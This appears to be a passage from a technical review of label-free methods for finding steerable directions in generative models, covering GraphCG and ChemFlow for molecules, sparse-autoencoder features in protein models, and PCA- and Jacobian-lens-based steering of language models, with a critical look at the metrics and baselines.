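A sequence succeeds if its calibrated values include at least γ different values (the diversity threshold) and never decrease, apart from a share of exceptions up to τ (the tolerance threshold). A direction's sequence monotonic ratio is the percentage of its sequences that succeed.

The example contains four different values and never decreases, so it succeeds even with γ = 4 and τ = 0. If the first similarity were 0.8, the sequence would start with a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 and fail at zero tolerance. With τ = 0.2, a full 20-step sequence could probably contain four such drops.

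Calibration can make a sequence count as a success even when its two ends, one reached by moving forward and the other by moving backward, are the same new molecule. Suppose that molecule has a similarity of 0.6 to the anchor. The calibrated values are then 0.6, 1 and 1.4, so the sequence is a success at γ = 3. The paper describes γ as a minimum number of distinct molecules, which would rule this case out, but its formula counts distinct similarity values.

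### GraphCG against random directions

Liu and colleagues gave each method ten directions and scored them on 100 sequences. One baseline used random directions, and another, called Variance, moved along the individual coordinates in which the codes vary most. GraphCG-P trains on noisy copies of one molecule, and GraphCG-R trains on pairs of different molecules. The table gives the percentage for each method's best direction.

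| Method | MoFlow, γ = 3, τ = 0 | MoFlow, γ = 4, τ = 0 | HierVAE, γ = 3, τ = 0 | HierVAE, γ = 3, τ = 0.2 | HierVAE, γ = 4, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 | 12 | 14 | 45 | 14 |
| Variance | 24 | 12 | 23 | 59 | 19 |
| SeFa | 4 | 0 | 4 | 41 | 4 |
| DisCo | 7 | 2 | not possible | not possible | not possible |
| GraphCG-P | 32 | 16 | 40 | 73 | 32 |
| GraphCG-R | 25 | 11 | 42 | 67 | 30 |

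On HierVAE, GraphCG's lead is too large to be due to sampling chance. GraphCG also leads on the average of the three best directions, which is 36 percent for GraphCG-P and 10 percent for random directions at the strictest setting with γ = 3.

On MoFlow the evidence is much weaker. GraphCG-R beats random directions by two points at γ = 3 and loses by one point at γ = 4. GraphCG-P leads by nine points, but with 100 sequences, a percentage of this size typically varies by four or five points by chance. Liu and colleagues also report the best result for each method, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The settings they list for GraphCG allow 32 combinations for each form of the edit, while random directions have nothing to tune.

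The appendix separates the results by the form of the edit, again with γ = 3 and τ = 0:

| Form of the edit | GraphCG-P, MoFlow | GraphCG-R, MoFlow | GraphCG-P, HierVAE | GraphCG-R, HierVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27 | 25 | 19 | 16 |
| Linear, no negative entries | 19 | 19 | 40 | 42 |
| Non-linear | 32 | 0 | 28 | 24 |

GraphCG-P scored 32 percent on MoFlow with the non-linear edit, so that result is not evidence for a fixed latent direction. The fixed directions scored between 19 and 27 percent there, compared with 23 percent for random directions. No form of the edit was best on both generators, and the ordinary linear edit did worse on HierVAE than moving along the coordinates with the highest variance.

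A direction's score also depends on how often it changes the molecule. On HierVAE, GraphCG-P's best score drops from 62 percent at γ = 2 to 40 percent at γ = 3 and 32 percent at γ = 4, while the score for random directions stays at 14 percent. Many of GraphCG's successes therefore seem to be sequences with only two or three similarity values, and a molecule that changes once or twice in 21 steps has few chances to break the order. Infrequent changes explain only part of GraphCG-P's lead, however, because it still has more than twice the score of random directions at γ = 4. The SeFa baseline's molecules, by contrast, change often and mostly in the right order, since its score on HierVAE rises from 4 to 41 percent when some falls are allowed.

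### Was the SeFa baseline really SeFa?

Liu and colleagues describe their SeFa baseline as principal component analysis of the latent space, and they list 100 or 500 training examples for it. Shen and Zhou defined SeFa to use only the weights of the generator's first layer, with no examples, so the description fits GANSpace better.

Principal component analysis would have little to rank if MoFlow's codes are as evenly spread as its training intends. Liu and colleagues cite GraphCG's large lead over SeFa as support for their view that graphs are harder to edit than images. But if they ran the SeFa baseline as described, the comparison doesn't show how well SeFa's own directions would have worked. DisCo's 7 percent is not very informative either, because its training collapsed so easily.

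### Factors that people recognized

For HierVAE, Liu and colleagues picked out four of the ten GraphCG-P directions and gave each a chemical meaning. As the step size rises from −3 to 3:

- Along one direction, the molecules lose halogen atoms, such as chlorine or fluorine.
- Along another, they lose hydroxyl groups.
- A third adds amides, groups in which a nitrogen atom is attached to a carbon that has a double bond to oxygen. The polar surface area also rises, which chemists use to predict how easily a drug crosses membranes.
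- The fourth lengthens flexible carbon chains, which increases the number of bonds that can rotate.

Amides are polar, so adding them normally increases the polar surface area, whichever method makes the edit. The paired changes in the last two cases are therefore not a sign of entanglement in the model.

The evidence for these names is a set of pictures showing two starting molecules per direction in the main text and four in the appendix. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 sequences along the "amide" direction gained an amide. The pictures show that the directions can have these effects, but not how reliably.

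Liu and colleagues also applied GraphCG-R to PointFlow, which generates shapes as clouds of points. For airplanes, negative steps along one direction removed jet engines and positive steps added them. Other directions changed the length of the fuselage or the size, shape and thickness of the wings. For chairs, they found directions for leg height and seat size. For cars, they found no obvious factors apart from overall size, which two different directions both changed. They did not calculate a sequence monotonic ratio for the shapes or compare the edits with random ones.

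### Steady change is not the same as control

The sequence monotonic ratio measures how steadily a molecule moves away from its anchor, which is only one part of steerability. A direction could add amides to one molecule and break open a ring in another, and both sequences would count as successes. Random directions succeed fairly often because nearby codes tend to decode to similar molecules, so almost any path leads gradually away from its starting point.

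Liu and colleagues also applied the ratio to eight properties, including molecular weight, drug-likeness and predicted activity against three proteins. On HierVAE with γ = 2, GraphCG-P's best directions succeeded in 50 to 56 percent of sequences for every property, compared with 1 to 11 percent for random directions. With γ = 4, GraphCG-P succeeded in 4 to 17 percent, almost matched by the Variance baseline at 2 to 17 percent, while random directions succeeded in 1 to 9 percent. GraphCG could thus often change a property once or twice in a consistent order, but rarely over a longer series of values.

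A steady sequence can also end in a molecule that nobody can use. Elabid and colleagues moved codes along directions fitted to labelled properties and tracked a score for how easy the decoded molecules would be to make. By this score, molecules farther from the starting point were harder to make. Computed scores are only a substitute for laboratory work, and Elabid and colleagues stress that their results do not establish anything about toxicity, binding or actual synthesis. Liu and colleagues add that current measures of editing do not capture activity cliffs, where a small change in structure causes a large change in biological activity.

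Some properties may have no fixed direction. In the molecule generator built by Elabid and colleagues, a linear probe explained only 9 percent of the variance in the number of spiro atoms (atoms at which two rings meet), while a small neural network explained 63 percent, so the code held the information, but not along a straight line. Accurate reconstruction also did not guarantee useful directions. Of their three models, the one that reproduced molecules most accurately kept returning the same molecule when they moved its codes.

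### Searching through the decoder

*Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) presents a label-free search that does use decoded molecules. The method, ChemFlow, learns ten flows, each of which moves a code in small steps whose direction can depend on where the code is. With J as the decoder's Jacobian and ∇φ as the step, training rewards a large value of

‖J∇φ‖²

so the flows follow steps that change the decoded molecule strongly. A second network has to tell from consecutive molecules which flow produced them, much as in the reconstructor method. Another term keeps each path smooth by making it approximately obey an equation from physics, such as the wave equation.

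The researchers tested ChemFlow on a VAE trained on about 4.25 million molecules. They moved 1,000 molecules ten steps each and applied a stricter test than the sequence monotonic ratio. A path succeeds if the chosen property never gets worse, similarity to the starting molecule never rises, and the path contains more than two different molecules. A relaxed version lets the property worsen by up to 5 percent of its range in the training data at each step, and the similarity rise by up to 0.1. The table gives average success rates over six properties.

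| Method | Property labels in training | Strict success (%) | Relaxed success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a property predictor | yes | 7.6 | 28.8 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | yes | 6.2 | 22.8 |
| ChemFlow, wave equation | no | 1.2 | 45.3 |
| ChemFlow, Hamilton–Jacobi equation | no | 2.3 | 25.3 |

Methods trained with labels did clearly better on the strict test, though even they failed more than nine times out of ten. The label-free wave flows led on the relaxed test, but much of that lead is weak evidence of control. For predicted activity against the dopamine receptor DRD2, the wave flow succeeded 86.4 percent of the time and random directions 87.1 percent. The correlation between that flow's steps and the predicted activity was only 0.031, so many paths evidently pass the relaxed test even though the property barely changes along them.

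Choosing one of the ten label-free flows for each property still required property scores after training. The same wave flow was the best choice for drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and a measure of solubility in fat, and most of the other nine correlated only weakly with any property. Seven of the ten Hamilton–Jacobi flows had similar correlations with ease of synthesis, between −0.28 and −0.45. The second network could apparently distinguish their effects on structure, but they did not give chemists seven separate controls.

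The paper attributes part of the success of random directions to the length of the latent codes. The latent space has 1,024 coordinates, and most codes are about 32 long. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given code, so moving 10 units along it lengthens a typical code to about √(32² + 10²) = 33.5. Many properties correlate with this length, so a random step can improve them without any information about chemistry.

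Testing both positive and negative steps would expose this effect. A property that depended only on the length of the code would rise with steps of either sign, so it would not consistently rise or fall from −3 to 3. GraphCG's property scores can therefore expose the effect if they use the unmodified property values, but its structure scores cannot, because calibration turns equal changes on both sides into a steady rise.

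Rewarding large structural changes can work against a chemist who wants to keep most of a molecule. One experiment started from 800 molecules with low penalized logP, an estimate of solubility in fat with deductions for large rings and difficult synthesis. After 1,000 steps, the label-free Hamilton–Jacobi flow had raised this score by an average of 20.6, compared with 11.8 for random directions. But when the result had to keep a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.6 to the starting molecule, the flow succeeded for only 8.6 percent of molecules, with an average gain of 0.7, while random directions succeeded for 21.1 percent, with an average gain of 2.4.

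### Newer generators of molecules, crystals and proteins

More recent work has made latent spaces easier to edit, but much of it uses properties or known categories to decide where to move. One obstacle to editing is that many generators of three-dimensional molecules give each atom or group its own code, so larger molecules have more coordinates and a single vector cannot be added to all of them. *Manipulating 3D Molecules in a Fixed-Dimensional E(3)-Equivariant Latent Space* (2025) describes a VAE with a fixed-size code, built to allow this kind of editing. Even with a fixed-size code, a small step may leave the molecule unchanged, as in *GraViti* (2026), a VAE for molecular graphs. Its example paths between two molecules therefore include only the distinct molecules decoded along the way.

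*Score-based 3D molecule generation with neural fields* (2025) reports that linear regression on the latent codes of a generator trained without labels predicts molecular properties well. The codes therefore contain chemical information, but changing them may not give control over those properties.

Some methods for crystals use the structure of a latent space without searching for directions. *FamilySpace* (2026) examines how a crystal VAE organizes its codes and then controls where generation starts. The starting region determines the mix of chemical families, and the model fills in the exact elements and the geometry. *Composable Crystals* (2026) learns a list of reusable building blocks, which it calls concepts, and recombines them to generate new crystals. Some of these concepts have no recognizable meaning, so naming is a problem here too.

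Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for label-free search in protein models. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025), a review, lists the method alongside fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval. *RumiFold* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to a language model that predicts how proteins fold. The researchers compared the features with existing annotations of 100,000 proteins and could label 13.7 percent of them, against 1.1 percent for an untrained dictionary. Training clearly found biological structure, but most features remained unlabelled. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain, which does not establish that they can steer the model.

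Steering can also damage the output, as it does in image models. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) covers stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, and one of its sample sequences from activation steering repeats a short pattern of lysine, proline and alanine dozens of times.

Methods that start from a chosen property don't have to search for a direction that happens to match it. *SLIM* (2026) edits molecules with a language model and sparse features directed at the target property. It reports that subtracting average activations, a simpler method common in steering text, failed to control molecular properties, so labels alone do not guarantee a usable direction. *PhAME* (2026) edits the codes of a graph VAE toward a desired biological effect in cells, with separate settings for how strongly to pursue that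 effect and how closely to keep to the original structure. GraphCG users can adjust only the step size, so a stronger edit usually also makes the molecule less like the original.

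## Language models: what differs, and what principal components find

Like molecule generators, language models produce discrete output, so a small step in the residual stream may leave the text unchanged. But a language model has no single latent code for the whole text, and its activations depend heavily on the most recent tokens. These differences make directions harder to find and test.

### Many vectors and no known distribution

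A transformer has a separate vector for every token at every layer, so a 500-token answer from a 32-layer model involves 16,000 vectors. Anyone steering the answer has to choose a layer, and usually adds the same vector at every token. Middle layers tend to work best, but the best one differs between models. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors while training models. The layer they chose in advance worked for Qwen models but not for a Llama model, which did better with layers on either side of it.

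A GAN's designers choose the distribution of its codes, so they can draw as many as they like and know which ones are typical. A language model's activations depend on the text it processes, and nobody specifies their distribution. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) learned this distribution by training a diffusion model on a billion activations from Llama models. They found that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer, to have the desired effect. Adding such a long vector can produce activations unlike any the model normally has, which makes the text less fluent. When they added noise to the steered activations and removed it with the diffusion model, the text was more fluent for the same steering effect.

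The context can even reverse what a direction means. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it made odd claims about chakras. The direction still worked for general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. In a GAN, earlier outputs can't change a direction's effect, because each image depends only on its own code.

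The effect of an edit is also harder to see. A person can see an edited face at a glance but has to read an edited text and compare it with the original. A single comparison is weak evidence, because a language model normally chooses tokens partly at random, so its answers vary even without steering. Once steering changes one word, that word affects all the later ones, so the two texts can differ in ways that have little to do with the direction.

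### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers nevertheless steer language models as they steer GANs, by adding a fixed vector. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a version in which every activation at a given layer is a sum:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

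The vector b is the same for every input. Each v is a unit vector that represents one concept and is nearly perpendicular to the other v's. Its coefficient α measures how strongly that concept is present. If this is right, adding a positive multiple of v₁ raises the first coefficient and leaves the others almost unchanged.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. In Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening one direction made the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge.

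Whether a feature appears linear can depend on how researchers define it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes identified a piece's color with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy reached 99 percent when the probes instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Frequency in the training data seems to matter too. Two models linearly represented the relation between countries and their capitals, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often.

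Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted as a feature it does not cover. They propose stating the hypothesis separately for each model, layer, feature and data set. They also distinguish the claim that a feature is linearly readable from the claim that the model uses it. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, whereas the theory that explains why it should arise applies to the last layer. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

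### Features that need more than one dimension

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is one-dimensional, is false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude together would not qualify, because they can vary independently, but the days of the week seem to. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, their activations lie in order around a circle, and experiments that changed activations on the circle indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such a circle to calculate with days.

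On a circle, no fixed direction corresponds to "one day later" for every day. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35). The nearest day to that point is Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), so the step moves Friday back a day.

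Following the circle does not guarantee a gradual effect either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered Llama-3.1-8B around it in equal steps. At an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the circle were seven separate states. At a late layer, the change was smoother. Their results also cast doubt on the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that positions between two days represent the time of day. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

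Gupta and colleagues also applied PCA to sentences that combined a clock time with a day. The first component mostly reflected the hour, and the circle of weekdays lay in the second and third. Keeping only the top two components would therefore drop one of the circle's two dimensions.

### Principal components of thirty answers

The closest counterpart to GANSpace for language models keeps exactly two components. In *Sampling Reveals Style* (September 2026), Ajit Mallavarapu and Ziwei Gu look for the ways in which a model's answers to one particular prompt differ in style:

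1. Sample 30 answers to the prompt, with the model's randomness set fairly high.
2. Record the activations at the penultimate layer for every token of an answer, and average them into one vector per answer.
3. Run PCA on the 30 vectors and keep the top two components.
4. For each component v, generate two new texts, the "poles", one with 0.6v added to the activations and one with 0.6v subtracted.
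5. Have a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read the two texts, name the main stylistic difference in one word and decide which text has more of it. That decision fixes the sign of the direction.

For a message celebrating a project launch, one component was labeled "Formality". The text at one pole began "Hey Team!" and the text at the other began "Greetings esteemed colleagues". The second text was also far more ornate, so the direction probably changed more than formality.

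Mallavarapu and Gu had far less data than GANSpace, which used a million codes for StyleGAN. Thirty vectors can have at most 29 components with nonzero variance, in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the components may depend a good deal on which answers the model produces.

PCA would not necessarily return the directions for single concepts, even with unlimited samples and even if the linear representation hypothesis held exactly. Suppose that formality and length have perpendicular directions and each has a variance of 1, but formal answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.6. The first component is then (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 1.6, and steering along it makes a text both more formal and longer. The second is (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 0.4, and steering along it makes a text more formal but shorter.

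The first principal component, like the strongest direction of a Jacobian, depends on the units of measurement. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that ranking directions by variance requires a way to compare lengths in different directions, while subtracting one group's average activation from another's does not.

### How well the labels matched people's requests

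Mallavarapu and Gu tested whether the components captured differences that people care about, using 20 prompts for descriptions, dialogues, personal reflections and workplace messages. Eight people listed up to five "magic sliders" they would like to have for each prompt. A separate program turned these requests and the labels into vectors and counted a match when the cosine between a request and a label was at least 0.65.

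With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, the method's precision, the share of its labels that matched a request, averaged 72.8 percent over nine runs. Its recall, the average share of a person's requests that the labels covered, was 43.6 percent. The researchers put the highest possible recall at about 51.7 percent, because people made an average of 3.9 requests per prompt and the method offered only two directions.

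They also applied PCA to numerical summaries of the 30 finished texts, without using the model's activations. Precision fell to 38.4 percent and recall to 21.2 percent, and the components mostly reflected length and vocabulary. This suggests that the activations contain stylistic information that is harder to extract from the text. But components of the text summaries cannot steer the model, so the labelling model presumably compared ordinary samples in this test and steered texts in the main one. The steered texts may have been easier to label.

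The matching threshold has a large effect on precision, as a test on a single run shows:

| Cosine needed for a match | Labels matched, out of 40 | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32 | 80.0 | 44.2 |
| 0.65 | 25 | 62.5 | 34.5 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 40.0 | 22.1 |
| 1.00 (same word) | 10 | 25.0 | 13.8 |

Some leniency is reasonable, since even "sarcasm" and "snarkiness" have a cosine of only about 0.68. But Mallavarapu and Gu also want to count "pragmatism" and "directness" as a match, and a writer might well want separate sliders for those. Precision fell steadily as the threshold rose, so the data show no natural cutoff, and the researchers say 0.65 is not an optimal value. At that threshold, this run was also ten points below the average of the nine runs.

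The recall figures add little evidence beyond the precision figures, because recall is 0.55 times precision in every row of the table and for the text-only baseline. If recall had been measured separately for each person, the ratio would probably vary. The ratio would also give a recall of 55 percent at perfect precision, which is above the stated maximum.

Precision is also easier to achieve than it may seem. If a label could match any request for its prompt, it had about 31 chances, because eight people made nearly four requests each. A general label such as "formality" would often succeed. By the researchers' measure, people's requests agreed with one another 47.2 percent of the time. The method's figure is higher, but that does not mean it predicts what a particular writer wants better than another person would.

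### What the labelling model adds

The labelling model is another source of error. Its instructions require exactly one word for the most prominent difference in style, so it has to name a style even if the two texts differ only in length or content. Mallavarapu and Gu do not report giving it texts steered along random directions, which would have shown how often a meaningless direction gets a plausible label. The labelling model also belongs to the same family as one of the models tested, Llama-3.2-3B. They acknowledge that language models tend to favor text from their own family, even when they aren't told its source.

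The stability test has the same problem. Across the nine runs, 82.5 percent of the labels reappeared among the top two for the same prompt, again with a threshold of 0.65. The test compares labels instead of vectors, so two runs could find quite different directions that both received the label "formality". The figure may therefore partly reflect the words the labelling model tends to use. Comparing the angles between components from different runs would be a more direct test.

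The human ratings of the poles are better evidence. The same eight people read the two texts for each direction and rated how well the texts fit the label. Of their ratings, 75.6 percent were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 90.9 percent of paired ratings were within one point of each other. Seeing the suggested label first probably raised the ratings, but people could still have rejected a poor label.

### When formatting dominates the variance

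On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, precision was only 35.3 percent, slightly below the text-only baseline on Qwen. Its answers differed most in structure and formatting, so the top two components captured those differences. This shows that PCA can miss what a user wants when something else varies more. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that the model's training emphasized following set formats, and that stylistic differences may lie in lower components, which they did not examine. They also used only the penultimate layer, so the model may still have clean directions for style.

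A component that captures the intended property may also contain unrelated material. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined components computed to control how readily a model agrees with its user. One end of the components favored words about reasoning, while the other favored words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "truly", along with fragments of code with no clear connection to agreement.

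PCA works better when researchers design the data so that the property they want to study varies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer the same questions in 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a ghost or a pirate, and averaged the activations for each role over many answers. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the usual helpful assistant. The roles' positions along this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The later components were less consistent across models, and Gemma's third was almost perpendicular to those of the other two.

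Lu and colleagues then built a similar direction by subtracting the average activation for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. Steering along this direction, away from the assistant, made the models more willing to take on other identities, and strong steering made some of them write in a mystical, theatrical style. The first principal component worked about as well for steering, but they recommend the subtraction because the first component may represent something else in other models. Their search needed no labels for individual differences between roles, though they had chosen beforehand to vary the roles. *EasySteer* (2025) includes a more fully supervised use of PCA, on pairs of texts that differ in a chosen property.

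### Named poles and working sliders

*Sampling Reveals Style* found that people could recognize the difference between the two ends of a direction, but it did not measure what happened in between. A direction that produced ordinary text at every step up to 0.5 and very formal text at 0.6 could still pass the test. The study also did not measure whether other properties stayed the same, or whether a direction found with one prompt worked with another. Steps larger than about 0.75 could make the text repetitive or ungrammatical. In preliminary trials, vectors made from labelled contrasting examples steered more strongly than the principal components, so the components seem more useful for suggesting what to control than for controlling it.

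A month later, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presented a writing program with sliders for up to three components. After comparing six layers on four prompts, Mallavarapu and Gu moved the search and the steering from the penultimate layer of Qwen3.5-4B to layer 21. Layers 18 to 24 best balanced a visible effect with fluent text, as judged by a language model. They still cite the earlier precision of 72.8 percent in support of the method, although that figure comes from a different layer.

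The new version also makes the step proportional to the length of the activation:

h′ = h + ‖h‖αv

The earlier paper's formula lacks the factor ‖h‖, so it is unclear how large a step of 0.6 was. The new sliders run from −1.5 to 1.5. If v is perpendicular to h, a slider at its limit makes the activation √(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 times as long. Chen and colleagues warn that such increases can push activations outside the range that the later layers were trained on.

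Sixteen people revised texts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. They averaged 3.2 minutes per task with the sliders and 5.7 with instructions, and found the sliders less demanding. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the changes the sliders offered. But they split evenly on which method they would rather use for their own writing.

Participants mostly agreed that the text changed as they expected, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. They were less sure that a slider changed only what its label described, with a median of 4.5, not reliably above the neutral value of 4. These ratings are participants' impressions, and the study did not measure the named property at different slider positions. It also did not include sliders for random or hand-picked directions, so some of the benefit may come from having sliders at all.

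To remove duplicates, the program drops the lower-variance direction when two labels share at least four consecutive letters. This catches "vivid" and "vividness", but not two directions that have the same effect under different names. For example, one prompt about a thunderstorm produced sliders called "Vividness" and "Sensory", whose effects could easily overlap.

A chatbot can also suggest sliders without using activations. Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight other people to compare the PCA labels with labels that GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, had proposed for the same four prompts. People preferred the PCA set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They judged similar shares of the PCA and chatbot labels useful (81 and 84 percent), but they found 29 percent of the PCA labels both useful and something they would not have thought of, compared with 17 percent of the chatbot's. The participants saw only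 the labels, so the test does not show which set would have made better sliders.

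## Language models: searching by downstream effect

Principal components are the directions along which a model's activations vary most, but in DeepSeek-7B-Chat they captured formatting, not style. A search can instead rank directions by how much they change the model's later layers. The simplest version uses the Jacobian J from a middle layer to the last. Adding a small step δ to the middle layer's residual stream at one token changes the last layer by about Jδ at that token. Each later token has its own Jacobian, and earlier tokens don't change because activations depend only on the text so far.

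The main difficulty with language models is that the Jacobian J changes with the text. Its size is a lesser problem. The residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 coordinates, so each Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries, compared with 1.6 billion for a large image generator.

### The Jacobian for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed a version of the Jacobian from the input tokens to the predicted next token. He froze the model's non-linear parts at the values they take for one prompt. The remaining calculation is linear and reproduces the model's output for that prompt with a relative error of about one in a million.

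The resulting matrices have only a few large singular values, and some of the singular vectors are easy to recognize. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden translated the leading output directions into their nearest tokens and often got "most" and "one". In other models, many of these tokens related to bridges and local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge. The input directions matched words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but also tokens with no clear connection to it.

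These matrices are of limited use for steering. Freezing the non-linear parts gives the right output for the exact prompt but not for inputs near it, so the matrices do not predict the effect of a small change. They also differ from prompt to prompt, but a reusable direction has to work on many prompts.

### Averaging over many texts

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It averages the ordinary Jacobian over many texts and combines the result with the model's output vocabulary. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write the average at layer ℓ as

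J̄ = average over texts and positions p of Σ ∂h(L, p′)/∂h(ℓ, p)

Here h(ℓ, p) is the activation at layer ℓ and position p, L is the last layer, and the sum runs over all positions p′ from p onward.

The model scores a token t by rescaling the last activation and taking its inner product with a fixed vector uₜ. A small step δ at layer ℓ changes the last layer by J̄δ on average, so apart from the rescaling it changes the token's score by

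uₜᵀJ̄δ = vₜᵀδ, where vₜ = J̄ᵀuₜ

Among steps of equal length, this is largest when δ points along vₜ. The lens therefore gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary, labeled by that token.

If we treat size and roundness in the toy generator as the two tokens, J̄ has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The direction for "size" is then (2, 1), along which size rises fastest. A unit step in this direction raises size by 2.24 but also raises roundness by 0.45, whereas a step along (1, 0) changes size alone. The labelled method of Shen and colleagues also gives the direction (2, 1).

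A lens can be fitted on ordinary text without labels. According to *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty in language models, Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat established alternatives, and that adding more brought diminishing gains. The lens works best after the first third of the layers and before the final ones, which mostly encode the next token. The R-Lens, a variant, changes how the calculation passes backward through the network, which limits the build-up of errors and gives cleaner results in earlier layers.

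### Steering toward a chosen word

Murphy and Brostow tested the directions on 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each of 300 chosen words, they added its direction to a layer about halfway through the model, at every position from the 16th onward in 16 passages. The added vector was as long as a typical activation. In 18 models, the chosen word then ranked first among 1,500 candidate words in 92 to 100 percent of cases. In Qwen3-8B, it ranked first in 52 percent of cases at this layer but 98.7 percent at a later one.

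The lens also predicted side effects. Steering toward word s should change the score of word t in proportion to vₜᵀvₛ, so steering toward "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Although this formula strictly holds only for tiny steps, the predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70 across the 19 models, compared with at most 0.04 when Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words.

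However, getting a model to rank a word first is easier than getting it to write well about that word. Adding a step as long as the activation and perpendicular to it makes the activation about 1.4 times as long. Steering this strong may damage fluency, a problem Shafran and Geva found in Llama and Mistral. The result shows that the directions control individual word scores, which is weaker than controlling a whole text.

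Murphy and Brostow fitted a single rotation between two models' directions for some words, and found that it also roughly converts one model's directions for other words into the other's. They took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B. Adding the rotated vector to a photograph of a dog made the model answer "elephant". They also placed two copies of a photograph side by side and added such vectors to only one half. The model named the new object in that half in 92 percent of tests.

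Some of this agreement comes from the output vocabulary alone. Late-layer directions from different model families scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical geometry, and the vocabulary vectors uₜ scored 0.64 without any Jacobian.

### What averaging keeps and loses

An average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it came from. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they split the length of J̄v into three factors:

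‖J̄v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a, is the average size of the response in the last layer. The second, lag coherence, is the share of the response that remains after averaging over later tokens in the same text. The third, context coherence, is the share that then remains after averaging over texts. Both shares lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a step along v changes the last layer by (2, 0) at every later token in one text and by (0, 2) in another. The response has length 2 in both texts, so a is 2. Nothing cancels within either text, so the lag coherence is 1. The average over the two texts is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so the context coherence is 1.41/2, or about 0.71. If the second text's response were (−2, 0), the average would be zero, and the lens would miss the direction even though a step along v strongly affects both texts.

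The lens therefore favors information that stays the same across many tokens, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes with every word, such as the part of speech. It also tends to lose directions whose effect depends on context. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating true from false answers could reverse during a conversation, and averaging could cancel the effect of such a direction.

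The formula does not include how much the activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. In Gurnee and colleagues' results, the sparse combinations of token directions that the lens assigns to activations never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance. Principal components can therefore miss these directions, but they do not always. In Qwen3-14B, components after the fifth produced responses about as large as those from the lens's directions.

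Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on four open models, with text they had not used to fit the lens. In all four, the singular vectors of J̄ had higher coherence than random directions, and all three factors declined steadily from the first singular vector to the last. Principal components and two other linear methods, one of which looks for slowly changing signals, produced much less orderly rankings. The researchers used one data set and one layer per model, and they measured coherence, not whether people could recognize what a direction did.

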